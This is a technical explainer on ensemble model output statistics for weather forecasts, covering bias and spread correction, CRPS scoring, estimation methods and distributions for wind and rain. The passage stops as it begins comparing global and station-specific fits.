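# Ensemble model output statistics for weather forecasts: one global fit or a separate fit for each station

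## Ensemble forecasts, their typical errors and how forecast distributions are scored

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is a regression that turns a set of weather model runs into a probability distribution for one quantity at one place, such as the noon temperature at an airport two days ahead. It corrects the average of the runs, which is often too high or too low, and their spread, which is usually too small. Forecasters can estimate its coefficients from the records of all stations (a global fit, though "global" does not mean worldwide) or separately for each station from that station's own record (a station-specific fit). The two fits give different probabilities at a station from the same model runs.

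A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and computes how it will change. The estimate contains errors, the model simplifies the physics, and small errors grow during the computation. A single run gives one number, with no indication of how uncertain it is. Weather services therefore run an ensemble of forecasts for the same time, called members, which start from slightly different conditions or use different model physics. Ideally, as Gneiting (2014) explains in *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*, the members behave like a random sample from the distribution of possible weather. In that case, if 10 of 50 members forecast a temperature below freezing, the probability of frost is 20%.

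Ensembles differ in size and detail. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a global ensemble. ECMWF (2025) lists 50 members, four runs a day, a grid spacing of 9 km and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The German Weather Service runs 20 members over a much smaller area on a 2.2 km grid.

### From the model grid to a station

A model computes values for grid boxes, but a thermometer measures the air at one spot, so the forecast for a station has to be derived from the grid. The simplest method is to take the value at the nearest grid point. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (Lerch, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) does this for every member of the German ensemble at 170 stations. Bilinear interpolation instead takes a weighted average of the four surrounding grid points, with more weight on the nearer ones.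 *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005), which introduced EMOS, uses it for stations in the Pacific Northwest of North America. *COBASE* (2025) uses it for temperatures from the Austrian network of about 300 stations.

Neither method adds detail that the grid lacks, and ECMWF's user guide shows how much that can be. For its forecast charts, ECMWF picks the nearest of the four grid points around a place whose box is more than half land, or the nearest sea point if there is none. It then adjusts the temperature for the height difference at a fixed 5.5 °C per kilometre. For Vevey, on Lake Geneva, the chosen point is at 693 m in the model and the town is at 412 m, so the adjustment adds about 1.5 °C. On Mount Teide in Tenerife, the model surface is about 1,400 m too low by the guide's figures,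 so the adjustment subtracts nearly 8 °C. A fixed rate is a poor assumption on nights when cold air has pooled under warmer air.

Coasts cause a different problem. Newport, in the middle of the Isle of Wight, and Ventnor, on its shore, get the same grid point, so their raw temperature forecasts differ only by the height adjustment. These examples date from 2023, when the members ran on an 18 km grid, and the present grid is finer. But even on the German grid, Lerch and colleagues found some of the largest wind gust errors at high-altitude stations. Nipen (2017) described temperature errors above 10 °C as "not uncommon" along the Norwegian coast, where the ECMWF grid cannot resolve the shoreline.

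### Bias and underdispersion

Bias is the average of forecast minus observation over many cases. An ensemble mean that is 2 °C too low on average has a bias of −2 °C, and adding members does not reduce this bias if they all share the error.

Near-surface biases come partly from smoothed terrain and coarse coastlines, and partly from how the model treats near-ground turbulence, snow, soil and cloud. In a 2020 ECMWF memorandum, *Addressing near-surface forecast biases*, Irina Sandu and colleagues reported that the random part of near-surface errors had shrunk over the years while the mean errors had changed little. The biases also varied with season, time of day and location. On winter nights in 2018–19, the model was too cold over large parts of Europe south of 60°N and too warm in northern Scandinavia. This pattern became clearer when they left out most of the mountain and coastal stations.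 Neighbouring stations therefore share part of their bias, but local features such as a frost hollow, a sheltering wood or an exposed ridge also affect the bias at each site.

An ensemble is underdispersed when its spread is too small for its forecast errors, so observations fall outside the ensemble range too often. One reason is that the perturbations do not cover every source of uncertainty, and members that share a grid and most of their physics also share errors. Another is that the members forecast averages over a grid box, while station observations also reflect variation within the box and some measurement error. Variation within a grid box is larger in a steep valley than on a plain, so the shortfall in spread also differs between stations.

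A recent change at ECMWF illustrates the second cause and shows that a spread that suits the grid box can be too narrow for a station. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) describes a model version that reduces the ensemble spread for 10-metre wind by 15%, because the earlier spread was too large. Measured against observations, the ensemble's accuracy score for wind and precipitation got worse by up to 3%. When the verification allowed for the difference between a grid box and a single point, the old and new wind forecasts scored nearly the same. ECMWF put this version into operation on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

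Newer models still have this problem. Baran and Lakatos (2025), in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts*, found that every statistically corrected version of ECMWF's wind forecasts was better calibrated than the raw ensemble, at both 9 km and 36 km resolution. Ensembles from AI weather models have the same fault. The raw forecasts in *Xaurora* (2026) are underdispersed, most of all at short lead times (lead time is the time from the start of a forecast to the moment it is for).

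### Spread and error

If the truth behaves like one more member, spread and error must match on average. For an ensemble of $m$ members with mean $\bar x$, and a true value $y$,

$$\text{average of } (\bar x - y)^2 \;=\; \frac{m+1}{m} \times \text{average ensemble variance}.$$

The factor exceeds one because the mean of a finite sample has sampling error. It is 1.2 for five members and 1.02 for fifty. In practice, the squared bias and the variance of the observation errors also enlarge the left side. Bias therefore looks like underdispersion if one compares only the two averages. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, recommend accounting for both bias and observation error, and they show that even then equality does not prove that the spread is correct.

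They reconsider a case that earlier work had classed as underdispersed. The members' standard deviation about the long-term average is twice that of the truth, and the correlation is 0.9 both between two members and between a member and the truth. With a true variance of 1, the ensemble variance is 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.4, while the mean squared error of a large ensemble's mean is 1.0. Halving every member's departure from the long-term average brings both numbers to 0.1. The forecasts are then reliable with less spread than before, although the original mismatch seems to call for more. EMOS can make this kind of correction because it rescales the ensemble mean as well as setting the variance.

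"Spread-error relationship" can also refer to whether forecasts with a wider ensemble tend to have larger errors on individual days. For sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, Gneiting and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between the ensemble variance and the squared error of individual forecasts, and 0.52 for daily averages over the region. In one 40-day period the correlation was only 0.11. The correlation for individual forecasts would be well below 1 even if the variances were perfect, because each error is a single random draw. The spread therefore carries some information about the day's uncertainty, but how much varies with the period.

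### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast distribution can be wrong in its centre, width or shape, and one observation per day reveals little about any of these, so verification uses many cases. Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 30% probability should happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is, and it depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set the goal of maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

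Their simulation shows why both matter. Each day has a state $\mu$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. A forecaster who knows $\mu$ issues that distribution. Another ignores $\mu$ and issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Both forecasts pass the usual test of calibration, but the second is 41% wider.

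The usual test for a raw ensemble is a histogram of the observation's rank among the sorted members. With $m$ members there are $m+1$ possible ranks, equally likely if the observation behaves like a member, so the **rank histogram** of many cases should be flat. For a continuous distribution with distribution function $F$, the counterpart of the rank is $F(y)$, the forecast probability of a value no higher than the observation $y$. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the forecast is normal with mean 4 °C and standard deviation 2 °C and the observed temperature is 7 °C, the PIT value is 0.93. A **PIT histogram** shows the distribution of these values over many cases.

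Both kinds of histogram have the same typical shapes. A U shape points to underdispersion, because too many observations land at or beyond the edges. A dome points to too much spread, and a slope to bias. When forecasts are too low, observations pile up on the right. These readings can be wrong, because the misdiagnosed case above also produces a U, and opposite errors at different stations can cancel in a pooled histogram.

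**Coverage** reduces the same check to one number, the share of observations that fall inside a central forecast interval. The range from the lowest to the highest member encloses $m-1$ of the $m+1$ slots, so its nominal coverage is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, which is 66.7% for five members and 90.5% for twenty. Coverage should match the nominal value, and among forecasts that meet this condition, narrower intervals are better.

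### The CRPS and the skill score

Ranking two forecasts calls for a single number that takes in calibration and sharpness together. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, give these two equivalent forms among others:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx \;=\; E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,E|X-X'|.$$

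In the integral, $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ is 0 below the observation and 1 at or above it, so the score integrates the squared difference between the forecast distribution function and a step function at the observed value. In the second form, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the observation, and the second subtracts half the average distance between two draws. The CRPS has the same unit as the forecast variable, lower values are better, and for a single-valued forecast it equals the absolute error. It is also a proper score, which means that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by issuing a distribution other than the one they believe to be true.

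If three ensemble members forecast 2, 4 and 6 °C and the observation is 7 °C, their distances to the observation are 5, 3 and 1 °C, with a mean of 3 °C. The distances between members add up to 16 °C over the nine ordered pairs (each member also pairs with itself, at distance 0), so half their average is 16/18 = 0.89 °C. The CRPS is therefore 3 − 0.89 = 2.11 °C. The integral gives the same result. The squared gap between the forecast and observed cumulative distribution functions is 1/9 from 2 to 4 °C, 4/9 from 4 to 6 °C and 1 from 6 to 7 °C, so the integral is 2/9 + 8/9 + 1 = 2.11 °C.

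Now change the ensemble and keep the observation:

| Members (°C) | Change | CRPS if 7 °C occurs | CRPS if 4 °C occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | none | 2.11 | 0.44 |
| 4, 6, 8 | shifted up by 2 °C | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| 1, 4, 7 | wider, same mean | 1.67 | 0.67 |

Shifting or widening the forecast distribution improves the score when the observation is 7 °C but worsens it at 4 °C. Either change is worthwhile only if it improves the average score over many days, and a regression such as EMOS can minimise that average.

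The skill score expresses improvement over a reference forecast as a proportion. It is one minus the ratio of the forecast's mean CRPS to that of the reference. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as good as the reference scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. The following results use the raw ensemble as the reference and come from Gneiting and colleagues (48-hour forecasts, spring 2000, five members) and Lerch and colleagues (12-hour forecasts, 2021–2023, twenty members).

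| Variable | Nominal coverage | Coverage, raw → EMOS | Interval width, raw → EMOS | Mean CRPS, raw → EMOS | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level pressure (mb) | 66.7% | 53.9% → 65.9% | 3.93 → 4.71 | 1.61 → 1.39 | 0.14 |
| Temperature (°C) | 66.7% | 28.7% → 68.6% | 2.55 → 5.43 | 2.07 → 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Wind gusts (m/s) | 90.5% | 67.9% → 92.0% | 3.91 → 5.96 | 1.12 → 0.97 | 0.13 |

The raw temperature ensemble was the sharpest relative to its errors and by far the worst calibrated. The observation fell outside its range more than 70% of the time. EMOS roughly doubled the interval width and still lowered the CRPS by more than a fifth.

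Mean scores are comparable only over the same cases, since some seasons and places are harder to forecast than others. Chance can also change the ranking of forecasts, even with many cases. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated observations from a normal distribution and scored several competing forecasts. With 1,000 cases, a log-normal forecast had a better mean CRPS than a normal one with estimated parameters. The normal forecast correctly ranked ahead only with a million cases. They advise giving confidence intervals with any ranking, for instance by recomputing the mean score on many random resamples of the cases.

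## Fitting the EMOS regression

Regressing past observations on past ensemble forecasts removes bias, and the scatter around the regression line gives a variance for the next forecast. In ordinary regression that variance is the same every day, however much the ensemble members differ. EMOS, as Gneiting and colleagues defined it in 2005, lets the variance depend on the spread of the ensemble.

### The model and its coefficients

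For an ensemble with members $X_1,\dots,X_m$ and variance $S^2$, the forecast is a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$N\big(a+b_1X_1+\dots+b_mX_m,\;\; c+dS^2\big).$$

The intercept $a$ and the weights $b_1,\dots,b_m$ correct the centre of the forecast. The weights also reflect how much each member contributed over the training period, given the others. The coefficients $c$ and $d$ correct the forecast's width. The coefficient $d$ rescales the ensemble variance, and $c$ is the error variance that remains when all members agree. The method is also called nonhomogeneous regression because the variance changes between forecasts.

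Many ensembles need a simpler version. ECMWF's 50 members differ only by random perturbations, so member 7 today has no more in common with yesterday's member 7 than with any other, and a separate weight for it would be meaningless. Such members share one coefficient on the ensemble mean $\bar x$:

$$N\big(a+b\,\bar x,\;\; c+dS^2\big).$$

This version has four coefficients whatever the ensemble size and is still standard. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) uses it as the first correction for temperature and wind speed. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies it to AI weather forecasts at each grid point.

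Some ensembles fall between the two versions. Lerch (2016), in *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events*, gave the unperturbed run of a Hungarian ensemble its own weight and the ten perturbed members a shared weight. Equal weights lose information when the members differ, and they made the scores up to 7% worse for the five-member Pacific Northwest ensemble.

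Suppose that $a=2$, $b=0.9$, $c=1$ and $d=1.5$ for temperature in °C. An ensemble mean of 10 °C becomes a forecast centre of 11 °C, while 20 °C stays at 20 °C, so the bias correction can vary with temperature. If the ensemble variance is 1, the forecast variance is 2.5 and the forecast standard deviation is 1.6 °C. If the ensemble variance is 4, the forecast standard deviation rises to 2.6 °C.

A value of $d$ near zero means that the ensemble variance barely helped predict the size of the errors in the training data. The forecast then has nearly the same width every day, and EMOS reduces to ordinary regression. The $c$ term supplies the missing variance, so the fit has not failed.

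The two variance coefficients can also be hard to estimate separately. In the case Dirkson and Buehner reconsidered, the correct fit to departures from the long-term average has $b=0.5$ and a forecast variance of 0.1. If the ensemble variance is 0.4 every day, then $c=0$ with $d=0.25$ gives the same forecasts as $c=0.1$ with $d=0$. Estimating $c$ and $d$ separately requires days with different ensemble variances.

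### Minimum CRPS estimation

Gneiting and colleagues proposed choosing the coefficients that give the lowest mean CRPS on the training data. For a normal distribution, the CRPS integral has an exact solution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}\big(N(\mu,\sigma^2),y\big)=\sigma\Big\{z\,[2\Phi(z)-1]+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\Big\},\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $z$ is the forecast error in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. For a forecast mean of 4 °C and an observation of 7 °C, the score is 2.44 °C if the standard deviation is 1 °C and 1.99 °C if it is 2 °C.

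The fit minimises the average of this score over many cases, where a case is one forecast with its observation, at one station on one day. For case $i$, the software computes $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ from that day's ensemble and a trial set of coefficients, and inserts them in the formula. The average of the $k$ scores,

$$\Gamma(a,b_1,\dots,b_m,c,d)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{CRPS}\big(N(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2),y_i\big),$$

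depends only on the coefficients, because the forecasts and observations are already known. In a global fit the sum runs over all stations, and in a station-specific fit over the days of one station.

No formula gives the minimum of $\Gamma$ directly, so a computer has to search for it. Gneiting and colleagues used the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno (BFGS) algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to lower $\Gamma$ and uses the changes in slope to estimate the curvature. *COBASE* uses the same algorithm but calculates the CRPS from samples instead of using the exact formula.

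The search must also avoid negative variances, which a negative $d$ could produce on a day with a large spread. The 2005 solution was to write $d=\delta^2$ and search over $\delta$, which can take any value. The constant $c$ caused no trouble in practice. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, write both $c$ and $d$ as squares. They do the same for $b$, so that a higher ensemble mean can never lower the centre of the forecast. Modelling the logarithm of the standard deviation instead also keeps the standard deviation positive for any coefficients.

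Because $d=\delta^2$, the slope of $\Gamma$ with respect to $\delta$ is zero at $\delta=0$, so a search that starts there leaves $d$ at zero even if a positive value would fit better. More generally, Gneiting and colleagues warned that the algorithm may not reach the best solution and that the result can depend on where it starts. They found that starting values from past experience usually worked. Without such experience, it is reasonable to take $a$ and the weights from an ordinary regression, set $c$ to the residual variance, and give $d$ a small positive value. Repeating the search from several starting points shows whether the result is stable.

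### Maximum likelihood as an alternative

The classical method, maximum likelihood, chooses the coefficients that make the training observations most probable. For EMOS this is the same as minimising the average logarithmic score,

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The logarithmic score grows with the square of a large error, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to it. For a standard normal forecast, increasing the error from two to four standard deviations raises the CRPS from 1.45 to 3.44 and the logarithmic score from 2.9 to 8.9. A few very poor forecasts therefore influence a maximum likelihood fit more than a minimum CRPS fit, and can cause it to widen every forecast.

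In the 2005 comparison on test data, that is what happened:

| Variable and method | Coverage (nominal 66.7%) | Interval width | Mean CRPS | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, maximum likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 °C | 1.615 | 2.490 |
| Temperature, minimum CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 °C | 1.606 | 2.487 |
| Pressure, maximum likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 mb | 1.394 | 2.327 |
| Pressure, minimum CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 mb | 1.393 | 2.326 |

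For temperature, maximum likelihood produced intervals 9% wider than those from minimum CRPS estimation, and the wider intervals covered too many observations. The scores differed very little, though, and for pressure the two methods performed similarly.

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, traced the disagreement between maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation to the shape of the forecast distribution. They used ECMWF temperature forecasts for 11 stations in central Europe from 2011 to 2016, and fitted a separate model for each of the 311 available combinations of station and lead time. At an Alpine station, normal distributions fitted by maximum likelihood were too wide, which produced a hump in the middle of the PIT histogram. Minimum CRPS estimation gave narrower forecasts and flattened the middle of the histogram,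 but too many observations fell in the tails. Neither method calibrated the forecasts, because large errors were more common than under a normal distribution.

They then replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, which is also bell-shaped but has an extra parameter for the heaviness of its tails. At the Alpine station, minimum CRPS estimation and maximum likelihood now gave almost the same well-calibrated forecasts. Across all 311 fits, the t distribution had a lower CRPS than the normal in 80% of cases with minimum CRPS estimation and in 86% with maximum likelihood. A logistic distribution, which has moderately heavy tails, did better than the normal in 59% and 76% of cases, respectively.

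The study also included a simulation with known coefficients, in which the observations came from a logistic distribution. When the model also used a logistic distribution, both methods recovered the coefficients, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less between repetitions. When the model used a normal distribution, both methods overestimated the constant in the equation for the spread, and maximum likelihood overestimated it more.

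The 2005 result is therefore weak evidence for preferring minimum CRPS estimation in general. Fitting a model both ways is more informative, since a clear difference in forecast width suggests that the assumed distribution has the wrong tails. A global fit can also produce heavy tails, because errors that are normal at every station but larger at some than at others have heavier tails than a normal distribution when pooled. This may have contributed to the wide temperature intervals in 2005, when all stations shared the same coefficients.

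### An example: Hope Airport

Gneiting and colleagues illustrated the method with a 48-hour forecast of sea-level pressure at Hope Airport in British Columbia, which started on 25 May 2000. The five members came from one regional model with starting conditions from different sources. Three (AVN, ETA and NGM) used analyses from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, GEM used a Canadian analysis and NOGAPS one from the US Navy. The most recent 40 days of available forecasts and observations gave the following coefficients:

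| Coefficient | Unrestricted weights | Nonnegative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept $a$ | 135.61 | 130.34 |
| Weight of AVN | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Weight of GEM | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Weight of ETA | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| Weight of NGM | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Weight of NOGAPS | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Variance constant $c$ | 5.74 | 5.88 |
| Spread coefficient $d$ | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 mb, a difference of 13.1 mb. The central 66.7% interval of the unrestricted EMOS forecast was only 1007.3 to 1011.9 mb. With the variance coefficient $d=0$, the forecast variance is 5.74 and the standard deviation is 2.40 mb. Two thirds of a normal distribution lies within 0.97 standard deviations of its mean, so the interval extends 2.3 mb either side of about 1009.6 mb. The PIT value was 0.28, which puts the observation near 1008.2 mb, inside both ranges.

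The unusually large disagreement between the members did not widen the forecast at all, because the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error had been only 0.11 in that training period. NGM, the member with the highest forecast, also had almost no weight. One good forecast is not enough to show that ignoring the spread was right, but the EMOS interval was narrower than the ensemble range in 28% of the study's pressure forecasts.

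None of these coefficients is specific to Hope Airport. Every station in the region had the same intercept, weights and variance that day, and only the members' forecasts differed from place to place. (The two-decimal weights are too coarse for recalculating the forecast centre. They multiply pressures near 1,000 mb, so a rounding error of 0.005 in one weight shifts the result by 5 mb.)

The weight of −0.16 for ETA means that a higher ETA forecast lowers the predicted pressure if the other members stay the same. This odd result arises because ETA, AVN and NGM were nearly redundant, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.97. When predictors are this similar, small changes in the training data can shift weight from one to another or make a weight negative.

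Gneiting and colleagues also proposed EMOS⁺, a version with nonnegative weights. It starts from the unrestricted fit, sets any negative weight to zero, recalculates the ensemble variance without that member, and refits, repeating until no negative weights remain. At Hope Airport, removing ETA made the NGM weight negative (−0.09), so NGM was removed too, leaving one of the three similar members in the final equation.

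Restricting the weights to be nonnegative made them easier to interpret without making the forecasts noticeably better or worse. The mean CRPS for pressure was 1.389 mb with the restriction and 1.393 mb without it, and for temperature it was 1.606 °C either way. The variance coefficients changed more. Over the test period for pressure, $d$ was mostly negligible in the unrestricted fits but mostly above zero in the nonnegative ones. An estimate of $d$ near zero can therefore come from redundant members that obscure the link between spread and error.

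### The Pacific Northwest study

The Hope Airport forecast comes from the study that introduced EMOS. The University of Washington ensemble ran on 102 days between January and June 2000 over the north-western United States and British Columbia. The data included 16,015 pressure and 56,489 temperature observations. For each forecast day, Gneiting and colleagues estimated new coefficients from the 40 most recent available days and applied them to every station. They chose 40 days after comparing several training lengths. They tested the forecasts on 39 days between 24 April and 30 June.

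This global fit had plenty of data for estimating its eight coefficients. The temperature record averages about 550 observations per day, so 40 days provide some 22,000 cases, while a single station with a complete record would provide 40.

The study also tested an ensemble in which a regression had corrected the bias of each member individually, which separates the benefit of correcting bias from that of correcting spread. For temperature, the mean CRPS fell from 2.07 °C for the raw ensemble to 1.89 °C after this bias correction and to 1.61 °C with EMOS. Coverage of the nominal 66.7% interval rose from 28.7% to 31.1% and then to 68.6%. The root-mean-square error of the central forecast fell from 3.18 to 2.95 and then to 2.91 °C. Bias correction accounted for most of the improvement in the central forecast but less than half of the improvement in CRPS, the rest of which came when EMOS also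 corrected the spread.

For pressure, bias correction alone made the probabilities worse. It narrowed the average ensemble range from 3.93 to 2.77 mb. Coverage fell from 53.9% to 40.7%, and the CRPS rose from 1.61 to 1.66 mb. A normal distribution fitted to the pressures observed in the training period had almost perfect coverage, at 67.0%, but its intervals were 11.83 mb wide and its CRPS was 3.32 mb, compared with 1.39 mb for EMOS.

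The EMOS temperature scores are also consistent with the forecast width. If observations come from a normal forecast distribution, the expected CRPS is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56 standard deviations. An average interval width of 5.43 °C corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.81 °C and an expected CRPS of 1.58 °C, close to the actual 1.61 °C.

The main weakness is the short test, which covers only 39 days of one spring. Nearby stations share the same weather, so the thousands of observations are far from independent. For pressure, the comparison of training windows used the same 39 days, which may make the result slightly too favourable. The published coverage is also an average over all stations, so it could hide intervals that are too narrow in the mountains and too wide on the plains.

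Some users need a set of ensemble members rather than a distribution, for instance to run a river model. Gneiting and colleagues suggest taking evenly spaced quantiles of the distribution, at levels $1/(m+1)$ to $m/(m+1)$, instead of random draws. Separate EMOS fits do not specify how errors at different places or times depend on each other, so such applications need a further step to restore this dependence.

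### Wind, rain and heavy tails

A normal distribution is symmetrical, has one peak and extends below zero, which is acceptable for temperature and pressure but not for every variable. Bayesian model averaging instead places a separate distribution around each member and takes a weighted average of them, so the forecast can have several peaks. Gneiting describes EMOS as simpler and easier to fit, and Bayesian model averaging as more flexible. EMOS users usually keep a single distribution but choose one that suits the variable.

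For wind speed, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2010), in *Probabilistic forecasts of wind speed*, introduced a model based on a normal distribution truncated at zero. The equations for $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ stay the same, but the density below zero disappears and the rest increases in proportion so that the total probability is still 1:

$$f(y)=\frac{\varphi\big((y-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{\sigma\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)}\quad\text{for } y\ge 0.$$

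With $\mu=2$ m/s and $\sigma=2$ m/s, the ordinary normal distribution gives negative wind speeds a probability of 16%. Truncation removes them and raises the mean to 2.6 m/s, so $\mu$ is no longer the mean of the forecast. With $\mu=10$ m/s, truncation has almost no effect. The CRPS still has an exact formula. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ and $p=\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, it is

$$\frac{\sigma}{p^2}\Big[z\,p\,\big(2\Phi(z)+p-2\big)+2p\,\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\,\Phi\big(\sqrt2\,\mu/\sigma\big)\Big].$$

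Kocsis and Baran fitted this model separately at 9,246 stations around the world, for both ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its AI ensemble. Very high winds in the training data sometimes drove the search to a large negative $\mu$ and a very large $\sigma$. The part of such a distribution above zero is close to an exponential curve, which has a longer tail than the model normally allows, but the resulting forecasts were useless. To prevent this, Kocsis and Baran added a penalty of 0.1% of the sum of the squared coefficients to the quantity that the search minimises, which applies only when the absolute values of the coefficients add up to more than 50.

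In a test from September to November 2025, the raw AI and physics-based ensembles both had a worse mean CRPS than a simple forecast made from the last 50 observations at each station. After EMOS, both were significantly better than this baseline up to day 11. EMOS also removed most of the difference between the two systems. The raw AI ensemble scored about 4% worse than the physics-based one, but after EMOS the physics-based forecasts were significantly better only up to day 4 and on day 15. Both ensembles remained somewhat underdispersed.

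The truncated normal distribution can still give strong winds too little probability. Lerch compared it with two heavier-tailed distributions, the log-normal and the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which has an adjustable tail. The test used one-day forecasts of daily maximum wind at 228 German stations between May 2010 and April 2011, with coefficients from a global fit:

| Forecast | Mean CRPS (m/s) | Coverage (nominal 96.1%) | Interval width (m/s) |
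|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.263 | 45.0% | 1.80 |
| Truncated normal | 1.045 | 92.2% | 6.39 |
| Log-normal | 1.037 | 93.2% | 6.91 |
| GEV | 1.034 | 94.8% | 8.22 |
| Truncated normal and log-normal mixture | 1.030 | 94.3% | 7.71 |

Most of the improvement came from applying EMOS at all. Changing the distribution reduced the CRPS by at most another 0.015 m/s, mainly at windy stations. The heavier-tailed models are also harder to fit. Minimum CRPS estimation was numerically unstable for the GEV distribution, so Lerch used maximum likelihood instead. The mixture has no exact CRPS formula and takes much longer to fit.

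The GEV distribution can also give negative wind speeds some probability, although this was rare in the German data. *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* (2020) prevents this by truncating the distribution at zero. The log-normal distribution, which Baran and Lerch proposed in *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2014), allows only positive speeds. For wind gusts, Lerch and colleagues use a logistic distribution.

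A user who cares mainly about storms can add a penalty to the CRPS for poorly calibrated tails. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) tests three such penalties on truncated normal forecasts for 124 stations. The penalties worsened the mean CRPS by 0.09%, 0.28% and 4.77%.

Rain needs a different treatment of zero because many days are dry. A truncated distribution gives no probability to any single value, so it cannot represent the chance of a dry day. Censoring moves all the probability below zero to zero itself. If the normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 were a rainfall forecast in millimetres, censoring would turn its 16% below zero into a 16% chance of a dry day. In *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013), Michael Scheuerer used a censored GEV distribution, which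 combines a chance of no rain with a long tail for heavy rain. Its parameters can depend on the share of members that forecast no rain as well as on their mean and spread.

*Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model* (2015) replaces the GEV with a gamma distribution shifted left and censored at zero. The gamma model performed slightly better than the GEV version on ensembles from Washington and Hungary.

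### The lead time gained by calibration

A lower CRPS is hard to judge on its own, so ECMWF expressed the improvement in terms of lead time. *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts* (Richardson, 2015) reports a study of forecasts from 2002 to 2014 at about 4,000 stations for temperature and wind speed and about 3,000 for rain and cloud cover. The team tried several calibration methods and found EMOS best for every variable. They fitted separate EMOS coefficients for each station, using a normal distribution for temperature, a censored GEV for rain and a truncated normal for the square root of wind speed.

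On average over the European stations, calibrated temperature forecasts for day 6 were about as good as raw forecasts for day 4, a gain of two days. The gain was the same for cloud cover, larger for wind speed and at least one day for rain. Improvements in ECMWF's models and observations had typically added one day per decade, so Richardson equates the effect of calibration with 10 to 20 years of model development. That comparison is for forecasts at individual stations and does not imply an equal improvement in forecasts of large-scale weather patterns.

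The temperature gain is broadly in line with earlier ECMWF studies. Gneiting summarises the gains in those studies as two to four days, with larger improvements in complex terrain and along coasts. Part of the gain in Richardson's study probably came from combining model runs better. Besides the ensemble, ECMWF had a single run at higher resolution, and EMOS gave that run a very high weight in the first few days.

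Calibration rarely made forecasts worse. The CRPS for ten-day temperature forecasts got worse at only four of more than 4,000 stations, and for wind speed and rain it got worse at none. Cloud forecasts got worse at a few stations, probably because the numerical search had failed. Calibration improved temperature forecasts by about the same percentage in 2014 as in 2004, even though the raw forecasts had become better.

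## What a global fit and a station-specific fit assume

The Pacific Northwest study gave every station the same coefficients, while ECMWF's 2015 study estimated separate ones for each station. Both kinds of fit can use the same regression and minimise the same score, but they average that score over different cases.

### Two averages of the same score

For station $s$ on day $t$, let $\bar x_{st}$ be the ensemble mean, $S_{st}^2$ the ensemble variance and $y_{st}$ the observation. A set of coefficients $\theta=(a,b,c,d)$ gives this case the score

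$$C_{st}(\theta)=\mathrm{CRPS}\big(N(a+b\,\bar x_{st},\;c+d\,S_{st}^2),\;y_{st}\big).$$

If station $s$ has $n_s$ training days and all stations together have $N$ cases, the global fit is

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1N\sum_s\sum_t C_{st}(\theta),$$

and the station-specific fit is a separate minimisation for each station,

$$\hat\theta_s=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1{n_s}\sum_t C_{st}(\theta).$$

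Papers use different names for the global and station-specific fits. *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (Rasp and Lerch, 2018) uses EMOS-gl and EMOS-loc. *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models* (Lerch and Baran, 2018) uses "regional" and "local". *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (Möller, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses Global EMOS and Local EMOS.

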